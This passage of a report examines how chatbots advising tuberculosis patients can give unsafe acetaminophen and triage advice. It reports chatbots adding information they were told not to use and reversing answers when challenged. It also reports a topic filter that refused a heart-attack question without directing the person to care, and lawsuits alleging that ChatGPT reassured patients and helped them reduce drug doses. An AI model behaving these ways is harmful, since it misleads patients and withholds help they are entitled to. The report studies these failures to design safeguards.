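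A language model could make such a chatbot easier to use by matching a patient's message to the best-fitting approved answer, which the software would then send unchanged. The model could still select the wrong answer, such as the one about coffee when the patient asked about acetaminophen. Showing the approved question above its answer would help the patient notice the mismatch.

KNCV gave its model, GPT-4o, more freedom, but instructed it in the prompt to use only information from a single document, which the team had compiled from nine public brochures and a list of frequently asked questions. KNCV also instructed it to discuss only tuberculosis in the Netherlands and to refer people to the municipal health service's website when the document had no answer. The faithfulness score shows that the model still often added information from outside the document, and it could add an acetaminophen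 limit in the same way.

In the pilot, 23 people asked the chatbot 350 questions. The tuberculosis professionals among them rated its accuracy 3.1 out of 5 on average. One participant reported that the chatbot sometimes contradicted its earlier answer when asked "are you sure?" Another asked what to eat during treatment, and the chatbot, which had no information about diet, suggested other websites. That was the safe response, but it left the patient to find the answer alone.

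The restriction also didn't solve language problems. The source document was in English, and in one conversation the chatbot replied in Arabic to a question in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. Developers have to test every language they offer and apply the pass rule for acetaminophen in each one.

### Questions and medication records

Even a correct general answer about acetaminophen can be unsafe for a particular patient. Before giving a dose, the chatbot should find out the patient's age and weight, which tuberculosis drugs they take, whether they have liver disease or drink alcohol every day, and what else they have taken. The software should require these questions whenever someone asks about a painkiller, because models tend to answer without asking them.

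A patient asked "Do you take any other medicines?" may say no because she thinks of a lemon-flavoured cold remedy as a drink. She is more likely to mention it if asked, "Have you taken anything for a cold, fever, pain or sleep since this time yesterday?" Each extra question makes an impatient patient more likely to give up, so a chatbot shouldn't ask for a patient's weight when the patient is only asking about cheese.

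Access to a medical record could shorten the list. In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) matched 2,257 health questions with anonymous patient records. Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question three times: without the record, with a basic summary of the person's details, conditions and medicines, and with the full clinical notes. Clinicians rated 95 sets of answers for helpfulness on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rating was 0.13 without the record, 0.53 with the summary and 0.49 with the full notes.

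A short medication list may therefore help as much as years of notes, and it exposes less private information. But the clinicians saw no significant improvement in safety. They had already rated the answers without records highly for safety, which left little room for improvement, and 95 questions are too few to detect a small change in rare errors.

Records also introduced new mistakes. An automated grader found errors about time in 2.79% of answers based on the summary and 5.74% of those based on full notes. Some of these answers treated discontinued medicines as current. A tuberculosis patient who finished pyrazinamide last month could get advice that assumes she still takes it. In one case, someone asked about mammogram results that weren't in the summary, and the model invented some.

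The record is least useful for medicines that patients buy themselves. It will probably list isoniazid and rifampicin, but not a cold remedy. The chatbot should show the patient the list, ask whether it is still correct, and then ask about non-prescription products.

### Drug labels and interaction databases

A chatbot that has identified the patient's medicines can look them up instead of relying on memory. Henry, Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o in mid-2025 in *Large language models management of medications*. They gave it 83 lists of three to six medicines and asked it to name the two that interacted, or to answer that none did. GPT-4o answered each list five times from memory and five times with a single web search.

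Letting the model search raised the average share of correct answers from 54.7% to 69.2%. But on drug lists with no interaction, the median share fell from 100% to 40%. A search for an interaction between two drugs nearly always returns something, and the model may have mistaken a vague warning for a real interaction. A patient could then needlessly go without ibuprofen.

A curated set of official documents should be more reliable than the open web. A similar test used *DART* (2025), a collection of Italian regulatory documents. Without the documents, GPT-4o missed about 21% of interactions, and about 31% of its warnings were false. Smaller, freely available models did much better when given summaries of the documents. Some models matched or beat established web-based interaction checkers, so a clinic can't assume that a conventional checker is always right.

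The largest gain came from a system designed around such sources. In *TxAgent*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to use 211 tools, many of which look up specific parts of FDA drug labels. The model answered 92.1% of open-ended drug questions correctly, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o. The comparison favours TxAgent, because GPT-4o had to answer without the tools and TxAgent's training examples also came from drug labels.

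TxAgent was almost equally accurate with brand and generic names, which would help patients who write "Tylenol". Its accuracy was only 56.5% when questions described a drug without naming it. If a patient writes "the red capsule from the hospital", the chatbot should ask a question to identify the drug, because even an accurate label is useless if it is for the wrong drug.

Retrieval doesn't help every model equally. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025), since updated with newer models, compared four models' prescriptions with and without retrieved information. Only GPT-5.6 Luna improved on all five measures, which included detecting interactions. Its largest gain was modest, from 4.25 to 4.54, and two reviewers scored answers for only 12 patient profiles. A clinic should therefore run its regression tests with and without retrieval before assuming it helps.

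For acetaminophen, the clinic also has to decide which document to take the limit from. An ordinary product label gives one limit for all adults and doesn't lower it for someone on isoniazid. Even if a search returned the right label, instead of the broad liver warning that misled the Argentine chatbot, it could still lead a chatbot to give the limit as 4 g.

### Adding up the acetaminophen

Software outside the language model can calculate the total dose and compare it with the patient's limit. For each product, the program multiplies the acetaminophen in one tablet or sachet by the number taken in the past 24 hours. It then adds the products together, along with any dose that the draft reply recommends:

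total = sum of (mg per tablet or sachet × number taken)

Suppose a 46 kg woman takes isoniazid and rifampicin. Since the morning, she has taken three sachets of a cold remedy, each containing 650 mg of acetaminophen. At 10:30 pm she asks whether she can take two 500 mg tablets for a headache, and the chatbot's draft answer is "Yes, adults can take up to 4 g a day."

| Time | Product | Acetaminophen |
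|---|---|---|
| 8 am | Cold remedy, one sachet | 650 mg |
| 1 pm | Cold remedy, one sachet | 650 mg |
| 6 pm | Cold remedy, one sachet | 650 mg |
| 10:30 pm (proposed) | Two 500 mg tablets | 1,000 mg |
| **Total in 24 hours** | | **2,950 mg** |

The Irish guidance for people under 50 kg sets her daily limit at 46 × 60 = 2,760 mg, so the proposed dose would take her 190 mg over. It would also exceed the limit for a single dose, which is 46 × 15 = 690 mg. The program blocks the draft and tries one tablet instead. That brings her total to 2,450 mg in four doses, and four and a half hours have passed since the last sachet, so this dose meets every limit.

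The patient would then receive a message such as "Take one tablet, not two. Don't take any more acetaminophen, including your cold remedy, before 8 am." The program should put its result into a sentence that a pharmacist has approved. If the model rewrote the draft instead, it could introduce a new error.

The program must total the doses over the 24 hours ending with the proposed dose. If it reset the total at midnight, a patient could take most of one day's limit in the evening and start on the next day's limit a few hours later. The clinic must also be able to enter a lower limit for a patient who is both underweight and malnourished, because the Irish table doesn't combine risk factors.

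The strength of each product should come from a maintained database or from the packet, because models don't reproduce strengths reliably. Henry and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list every form and strength of 290 drugs sold in the United States. Its list was fully correct for only 138 drugs, and it included an average of 1.14 nonexistent products per drug. In a separate test, its instructions for a diarrhoea medicine said to take one tablet when the stated dose required two. A similar mistake with acetaminophen could halve or double the total amount taken.

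If the program can't identify a product, it should ask for a photograph of the label. Counting an unknown product as zero could make an unsafe total look safe. Someone also has to keep the database up to date, including local brands such as Tafirol in Argentina.

The rule would also have stopped the reversed limit if the program had read the draft correctly. But free text is hard to interpret, and a program might not recognise "two of the strong ones" as a dose. It would be safer to block every acetaminophen dose the model writes and insert the calculated one.

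The program's result depends on what the patient reports. If the woman forgot to mention one sachet, the program would calculate 1,300 mg instead of 1,950 mg. The two tablets would still exceed the single-dose limit, but the program might give her the wrong time for her next dose. The rule also doesn't cover alcohol or symptoms of liver injury. If a patient has already exceeded the limit, a person needs to take over, because telling her to take no more is not enough.

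### A second model as checker

A second language model can look for errors that a simple rule doesn't cover, such as a failure to ask about yellow eyes. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a checker for model-drafted replies to patients at Stanford. One version received the patient's message, the draft and details from the medical record. Another also received up to five similar past messages with the clinicians' replies.

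A doctor reviewed 100 of the drafts and found at least one error in 57. The checker flagged 43 drafts when it didn't have the past replies and 36 when it did, so the second version passed at least 21 drafts that the doctor considered faulty. However, the second version found 59 of the 102 specific errors that the doctor had labelled, compared with 30 for the first, and raised 75 false alarms instead of 102.

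Only one doctor labelled the errors used as the standard, and another might have labelled different ones. The 57% also overstates how often the drafts were wrong, because the researchers chose half the sample from drafts that a checker had flagged. Even so, a checker that misses about two-fifths of the errors can't be the only protection against an unsafe reply.

Past replies can also mislead a checker. If a supporter once sent a patient the reversed acetaminophen limit, a checker that found that reply in the archive could mistake it for normal practice.

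Both models may also make the same mistake. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* includes a case about carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug that, like rifampicin, makes hormonal contraceptives less effective. Six models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral all failed to address the interaction, so choosing a different one of them as the checker would not have helped. In another case, only Gemini 3 Pro checked for the risk of stomach bleeding from painkillers such as ibuprofen, so it could have corrected the other five. The test's questions are unusually hard, so shared mistakes are probably rarer in ordinary use.

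A checker can help much less when it shares the first model's mistakes. Suppose a model writes ten unsafe replies in every thousand, and a second model checks them and catches 90% of errors unrelated to its own. About one unsafe reply reaches the patient if all ten errors are unrelated, but five or six do if both models make the same error in five of them. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found that a model's ratings of answers about surgery closely matched doctors' ratings, but it also warns that models can make correlated errors and favour their own output.

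A checker works less well when its instructions are vague. In the Dutch pilot, a model rated every reply for potential harm and gave each one a 0, meaning no harm. But the chatbot had told people that the municipal health service usually pays for a tuberculosis blood test, when it does so only in specific cases. It had also identified a yellow pill as isoniazid, although the colour varies by manufacturer. Guessing a drug from its colour could lead a patient to skip or repeat the wrong tablet. Asking the checker whether a reply identifies a medicine without its name or packet would be more useful than asking whether the reply is harmful.

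People who see many false alerts may start to ignore the correct ones. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a model that checked clinicians' decisions during visits and showed them alerts. Its results suggest that clinicians responded to the alerts and made fewer treatment errors as a result, although GPT-4.1 did the grading. But one clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections, even to patients whose notes recorded that they were vomiting everything they swallowed.

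### Treatment supporters and other human reviewers

A human reviewer can catch errors that all the software has missed. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye doctors in India to answer 144 patient questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third gave the model instructions for changing its draft. In one draft, the model told the patient that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during the operation. A doctor changed "No" to "Yes", a correction much like restoring the missing "no" in the tuberculosis prompt.

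The drafts helped overall. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer had been written, gave 14 harmful ratings to answers written from scratch and seven to edited drafts. Editing took an average of 28 seconds per answer, compared with 52 for writing from scratch.

Part of that saving came from the doctors editing only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%). One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". A treatment supporter might accept a 4 g limit for acetaminophen for the same reason, since it is right for most adults.

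Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

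The doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The scores cover all six cases, but the second group received flawed advice on only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the cases with flawed advice would be about 28 points. The doctors could ignore the model, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* (2026).

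Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the later ones. A supporter who has read good drafts for weeks is in a similar position when a bad one arrives.

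Both experiments tested diagnosis, and neither measured how many wrong messages clinicians sent to patients, so they can't show what share of faulty acetaminophen drafts a treatment supporter would send uncorrected. The share could be lower than the diagnostic results suggest, because a dose limit is easier to look up than a diagnosis. It could also be higher, because supporters have many messages to answer and some are social workers, who may not know the limit.

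Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients show why clinicians need to review them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 such studies. In one, GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if a clinician sent them unchanged. Cancer care is more dangerous than most questions about painkillers, and newer models may do better, but even at a much lower rate, a busy clinic would have harmful drafts to catch.

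### Workload and better ways to review

AI-drafted replies to patients don't always save time in clinics. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so staff had more text to look through. At a Dutch hospital, clinicians used drafts for 58% of messages, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. They wrote faster but spent longer reading before they acted, and the total time barely changed.

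Newer models still leave much of the work to clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations. The best models reduced the expected editing work by 25% to 26%, according to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine. The Argentine chatbot would give supporters several drafts for each message, which could take longer to check than one. A clinic that introduces drafts to save time may leave staff too little time to check them, so it should set aside time for checking.

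Reviewers need particular help spotting omissions. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that reviewers may still miss omissions. Unlike a clinician checking a note, who can remember the visit, a treatment supporter may have only the patient's short message. A checklist beside the draft could remind the supporter to look for the patient's weight, other medicines and symptoms of liver injury.

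Showing reviewers how much to trust each draft can also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of the advice for each case, averaged across three models from different families.

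The doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial doesn't show which of the two cues helped. A traffic light could make things worse when all three models make the same mistake, because a green light would encourage the reviewer to accept it. For acetaminophen, the calculated total is a better cue than a model's opinion because the supporter can check the figures.

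Hiding a bad draft without explanation can lead to other errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians on treatment decisions. Withholding inaccurate AI predictions undid much of the damage they caused when shown. But clinicians were then more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated than when they worked without AI, possibly because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. If the dose rule blocks a draft, the supporter should therefore see the reason, such as "190 mg over this patient's daily limit", and still have to reply.

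A clinic can measure how well supporters catch errors by occasionally giving them a draft to review that has a known fault, such as a reversed acetaminophen limit. The software must stop that draft from reaching a patient even if the supporter approves it. The clinic should tell supporters that it runs these tests, and should use the results to change the workload or the screen, not only to remind supporters to be careful. If supporters approve 5 of 20 faulty drafts, they miss an estimated quarter of them, though with so few drafts the true rate could be roughly 10% to 50%.

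## When a chatbot should send the patient to a person

If a patient may have taken too much acetaminophen, or has signs that a tuberculosis drug is injuring the liver, skin or eyes, the chatbot should send them to a clinician, poison centre or emergency service. It shouldn't wait until it is sure, because only an examination and blood tests can confirm or rule out either problem.

### After too much acetaminophen

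Anyone who may have gone over their acetaminophen limit should call a poison centre or emergency service at once, even if they feel well. The call doesn't always lead to a hospital visit. US poison centres handled 127,171 cases involving acetaminophen in 2003, and about half of those patients went to a hospital or other health facility, according to *Acetaminophen Poisoning*, a guideline for poison-centre staff (Dart, Erdman and colleagues, 2006).

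Staff following the guideline ask about the patient's age, the product and dose, how long the patient has been taking it, and any other medicines. They also ask whether the overdose was deliberate. Anyone who may have meant to harm themselves should go to an emergency department immediately, whatever amount they took.

For accidental acetaminophen overdoses spread over several days, the threshold for sending most adults to hospital is 6 g a day, or 150 mg per kg of body weight if that is less, for at least 48 hours. For people who take isoniazid, have alcoholism or have fasted for a long time, the threshold is anything over 4 g a day, or 100 mg per kg if that is less. A 35 kg patient on isoniazid would reach it at 3.5 g a day. This lower threshold is based mostly on expert opinion, but nobody has a better-tested figure for these patients. The reversed sentence in the tuberculosis prompt would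 have told these patients to take more than 4 g a day, an amount for which US poison centres would send them to hospital.

A patient on isoniazid who has taken 3.5 g of acetaminophen in a day is over the Irish limit of 3 g, but she is under the threshold for hospital unless she weighs 35 kg or less. She still needs to call, but advice by phone may be enough.

Waiting for symptoms is dangerous. After a single overdose, they are usually minor for the first 48 hours, according to O'Malley and O'Malley's *Acetaminophen Poisoning*, a reference article for doctors. Some people feel sick within hours, and others feel nothing. Meanwhile, NAPQI uses up the liver's glutathione, and liver injury appears one to three days after the overdose.

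Doctors can detect the danger earlier with a blood test. They measure the acetaminophen level four hours after a single overdose, or as soon as possible after that, and compare it with a chart that shows the risk of liver injury at each hour after the overdose. A sample taken before four hours may miss the peak.

The antidote, acetylcysteine, helps the liver replace its glutathione. It works best within eight hours of the overdose and can't save cells that NAPQI has already killed. After 24 hours its benefit is doubtful, though doctors still give it. If a patient takes an overdose at 9 pm and a chatbot tells her to ring the clinic when it opens at 8 am, she will be calling 11 hours after the overdose, when the antidote is already less effective.

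Repeated overdoses are harder to assess. Healio (2023) reports that the current US and Canadian consensus defines them as overdoses taken over more than 24 hours. The chart doesn't work for them, so doctors look at liver enzymes as well as the acetaminophen level. If the enzymes are normal and the level is under 10 micrograms per millilitre, serious injury is very unlikely. A low level alone is not reassuring, because the body can clear the drug after the damage has begun. *Severe Hepatocellular Injury With Transaminases > 20,000 IU/L* describes a patient who had taken too much for several days and whose acetaminophen test was negative. It is also less certain that acetylcysteine helps in such cases.

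Some hospitals can't measure acetaminophen quickly and have to rely on the dose the patient reports. Lim and Cha (2025), in *Evaluation of cut-off values in acute paracetamol poisoning*, studied 194 patients at two such hospitals in South Korea. Seven still had a toxic level 15 hours after the overdose. Nearly all of them had arrived late, and ten hours was the best cutoff for a late arrival. None of the seven developed liver injury, and the study excluded repeated overdoses. But at such hospitals, an accurate list of doses and times may be the best evidence the doctor has, and a chatbot can help the patient write one.

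### Warning signs from tuberculosis drugs

| Warning sign | Possible cause | What the patient should do |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow eyes or skin, dark brown urine, pale stools, repeated vomiting, or unexplained nausea or loss of appetite | Liver injury | Take no more tuberculosis tablets, acetaminophen or alcohol, and see a clinician the same day. Go to an emergency department if no clinician is available. |
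| Any of these with confusion, unusual sleepiness or bleeding | Liver failure | Call an ambulance. |
| Rash with fever, blisters, mouth sores or a swollen face | Severe drug reaction | Take no more tablets and go to an emergency department. Call an ambulance if breathing is difficult. |
| Blurred vision, or trouble telling red from green | Damage to the optic nerve from ethambutol | Contact the clinic the same day, before the next dose. |

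Urine colour causes the most confusion. Rifampicin harmlessly turns urine orange within hours of the first tablet, and the colour often fades before the next dose. Liver injury darkens urine with bilirubin, a yellow-brown pigment that a healthy liver removes through the bile. The urine looks like strong tea or cola and tends to stay dark all day. The stools may also turn pale and the eyes yellow.

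Rifampicin turns urine orange, which can hide the early darkening caused by liver damage, so patients can't always tell the two apart. A chatbot should ask when the colour started, whether it has become darker than the patient's usual orange, and whether the patient has nausea, tiredness, pale stools or yellowing of the eyes. If the urine has changed from orange to brown, or the patient has any of the other signs, they need a blood test that day. Red or brown urine in someone who is passing very little of it is also urgent, because rifampicin can occasionally damage the kidneys.

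Clinicians decide whether to stop the drugs mainly by measuring the liver enzyme ALT. They usually stop treatment when ALT reaches three times the laboratory's upper limit of normal if the patient has symptoms, or five times if not. With an upper limit of 40 units per litre, those thresholds are 120 and 200. A patient with an ALT of 150 might continue with closer checks if she has no symptoms, but should stop if she does. A chatbot that received only the ALT result would not have enough information to advise her.

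O'Malley and O'Malley note that ordinary doses of acetaminophen taken for days or weeks can raise liver enzymes to two or three times the upper limit of normal, usually without harm. A clinic that doesn't know about the acetaminophen might blame isoniazid for the rise and interrupt treatment unnecessarily, so the chatbot should tell the clinic what the patient has taken.

If a chatbot tells a patient with these signs to keep taking the tablets, a reversible injury could become liver failure, but if it only tells her to stop, the tuberculosis could return. Once ALT has fallen, usually to below twice the upper limit of normal, the clinic restarts the drugs one at a time to find the one responsible. If she is too ill with tuberculosis to wait, she may need other drugs in the meantime. She can't manage any of this at home. Leaving out only the suspected drug may encourage resistance, and many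 patients couldn't do it anyway because they take several drugs in one tablet.

A good instruction tells the patient what to do about the next dose and when to see a doctor, such as "Don't take tonight's tablets, and see a doctor today so that you can restart safely." The clinic should also receive an alert that stays open until a named member of staff has spoken to the patient.

### How well chatbots judge urgency

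The best-known test is of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms alone and one with test results added. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble reaching care, and whether someone else had offered an opinion on the symptoms. ChatGPT Health gave 960 replies, each time choosing one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department. Three doctors had set the correct levels.

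In 33 of 64 replies to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which was not urgent enough.

Those 64 replies covered only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health understated the urgency in 28 of the 32 asthma replies and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis replies. It missed no emergencies in a separate set of 128 replies about stroke, meningitis, a torn aorta and severe allergic reactions. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

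The pattern of errors is more useful than the percentage. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure but rated them as less serious because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the chatbot has trouble when the danger depends on how an illness will develop. This applies to an acetaminophen overdose because the patient may look well when she most needs treatment.

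ChatGPT Health also recommended too much care in 83 of 128 replies (65%) to patients who could have stayed at home. It mostly suggested a routine appointment, and it told none of them to go to an emergency department. An unnecessary appointment is much less harmful than a missed emergency, but a patient who gets an urgent warning after every mild stomach upset may ignore the warning when the problem is serious.

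In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of replies when the message included someone else's opinion, such as a friend's view that the problem was nothing serious, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. Most of the shifted recommendations were still acceptable. A tuberculosis patient might include this kind of opinion by writing that her sister had orange urine too and was fine.

Warnings about self-harm were also unreliable. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a link to a crisis line appeared with all 16 replies when the message gave only symptoms. When the message also included normal test results, the link never appeared, even though such results can't show whether someone is about to take an overdose.

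Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that OpenAI had already said ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". This disclaimer is not an adequate response to the study's findings, because people with urgent symptoms will use the service anyway.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, make a stronger objection. The original prompt made ChatGPT Health choose a letter and banned it from asking questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. They gave the same emergency cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in several formats:

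| Format | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Patient's wording, answer as a letter | 21% |
| Patient's wording, answer in prose | 50% |

Every prose answer that under-triaged the patient was classed as advising care within 24 to 48 hours, and most recommended being seen the same day. For ketoacidosis, the models typically advised the patient to check their glucose and ketones and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. A doctor who reviewed a small sample of the answers considered most of them safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so their results can't show that it triages safely, but they do show that the format of a test can triple the rate of under-triage.

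Conditional advice of this kind suits a diabetic patient with a glucose meter, but not someone who has taken too much acetaminophen, because no home test can show whether her liver is in danger. A chatbot should tell her to get help now, rather than to go to hospital if she feels worse.

A chatbot's confidence is no guide to when it should send the patient to a person. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate the urgency of each case and their confidence. They under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time, so a rule that escalated only uncertain answers would have missed them all.

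Tools built for triage may do better, though the comparison is rough. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. The studies used different definitions, and none reported a serious injury caused by the tools.

None of these results measures how chatbots handle an acetaminophen overdose or liver injury from tuberculosis drugs. Ramaswamy and colleagues plan to study medication safety and the use of languages other than English, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. Until chatbots have been tested on these emergencies, a tuberculosis service shouldn't rely on a model alone to decide when a patient needs a person. Fixed rules can trigger escalation for the doses and symptoms above. The model can escalate cases that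 the rules miss, but it shouldn't be allowed to cancel an escalation.

### When a topic filter gets in the way

An emergency rule is useless if another part of the software rejects the message first. *TBAid* describes a chatbot restricted to tuberculosis so that it wouldn't give bad advice about other illnesses. When a user asked about the symptoms of a heart attack, the chatbot declined to answer and recommended consulting a health professional immediately. It then listed eight symptoms of tuberculosis, including chest pain.

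Someone having a heart attack could read that list and decide that the pain came from their lungs. The reply urged them to get help but didn't mention an ambulance. The developers present this reply as an example of safe behaviour and report 100% accuracy in rejecting questions on other topics. That score doesn't measure whether the person who asked would reach help.

The published code includes a cruder filter, which rejects any message that contains none of ten terms, such as "tb", "cough" and "sputum". A patient who wrote "My eyes are yellow and I keep vomiting" would be told to ask about tuberculosis instead, but not to see anyone. "Should I see a doctor about my yellow eyes?" would pass only because "ct", the term for a type of scan, appears inside the word "doctor". The working version may differ from this code, since the heart-attack question contains none of the ten terms and still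 received a longer reply.

In the Argentine chatbot's evaluation, a content filter caused the same problem when it rejected a question about a widespread rash. Checking every message for an emergency before applying any filter would fix this. A chatbot could then refuse to explain heart disease but still tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

Two lawsuits filed in California in 2026 allege that ChatGPT kept people from the medical care they needed. Neither concerns tuberculosis drugs or acetaminophen, and their claims are not court findings.

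Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. He had recurrent dizzy spells and alleges that GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, advised him to stay at home and limit his movement. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, the chatbot allegedly replied that it was probably not dangerous, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters report. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, which doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused.

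The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT at first advised him to consult a professional but later stopped doing so. If that is right, a warning at the start of a long conversation is not enough, and the software should apply its emergency rules to every message. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, and that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem.

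Winters wants the court to make ChatGPT end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help. That would stop further bad advice, but it could also leave a frightened person with nobody to ask for the emergency number. It would be safer for ChatGPT to stop discussing treatment but stay available to help the person reach care.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that she was cutting her dose of the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine from 400 mg towards zero and that the chatbot reassured her about warning signs. Her parents sued OpenAI in October. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug and in effect practised medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued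 Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the woman had earlier asked ChatGPT about cutting antidepressant pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT allegedly approved and said this was common. A tuberculosis patient who is tired of nausea could ask for similar help with her tablets. A chatbot should therefore send a patient who asks about reducing or stopping a prescribed drug to the clinic, even if she reports no symptoms.

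### A patient who has taken 6 g a day

Suppose a woman in the United States writes to her clinic's chatbot at 9 pm on a Saturday. She takes isoniazid and rifampicin and has had a fever since Wednesday. Since Thursday morning she has taken two 500 mg acetaminophen tablets every four hours, day and night, which adds up to 6 g a day. She has been vomiting since lunchtime, and nobody is answering the clinic's phone.

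Her first message already contains enough to act on. Her dose is well over the 4 g threshold for people on isoniazid, and she would need to go to hospital even without isoniazid, because she has taken 6 g a day for more than 48 hours. The vomiting could come from the acetaminophen, the tuberculosis drugs or another illness, but the chatbot doesn't need to work out which. It should send an approved message before asking anything:

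> Go to the nearest emergency department now, even if you start to feel better. Don't wait for the clinic. Don't take any more acetaminophen or any cold remedy. Don't take your tuberculosis tablets until a doctor has examined you tonight. Bring all your medicine packets.

The warning about taking more acetaminophen is especially important if she misses her isoniazid. In the experiment by Zand and colleagues, volunteers made more NAPQI than usual the day after they stopped isoniazid. The hospital should know when she last took each drug.

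The chatbot should next ask about her symptoms and how she would get there. If she is confused, very sleepy, bleeding or struggling to breathe, or has no safe way to travel, she should call 911. The chatbot should also ask plainly whether she took the extra tablets to hurt herself. If she did, someone should stay with her until help arrives.

Other questions can wait until she is on her way. The answers go into a short note that she can show at the hospital desk, with a copy to the clinic:

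| Detail | Patient's answer |
|---|---|
| Acetaminophen | About 6 g a day since Thursday morning, in repeated doses; last dose 6 pm Saturday |
| Other products | No cold remedies or other painkillers |
| Weight | 52 kg |
| Tuberculosis drugs | Isoniazid and rifampicin; last taken 8 am Saturday |
| Symptoms | Fever since Wednesday; vomiting since lunchtime; urine darker than usual; eyes not yellow |
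| Alcohol | None |
| Intent | Took the tablets for fever, not to harm herself |
| Clinic | Phoned twice on Saturday evening, no answer |

The note needs the words "repeated doses" so the doctor knows not to rely on the chart for single overdoses, or on a low acetaminophen level. It should also include any dosing advice the chatbot gave her earlier in the week. If she followed a wrong limit, the clinic needs to find out before another patient gets the same answer.

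While she travels, she or a companion can call the US poison centre line, 1-800-222-1222, which is open day and night. She shouldn't delay leaving if the line is busy. A chatbot used in another country should give that country's numbers. If there is no poison centre, it should send her straight to a hospital.

She may not go, even after receiving the message. In one study in the review of triage tools, 53% of patients whom the tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or recovered, but a service can't assume that patients followed its advice. The software could ask her after 15 minutes whether she has left. If she hasn't, or doesn't reply, it should alert an on-call staff member, who phones her and then her emergency contact. If neither answers, the staff member asks the emergency services to check on her.

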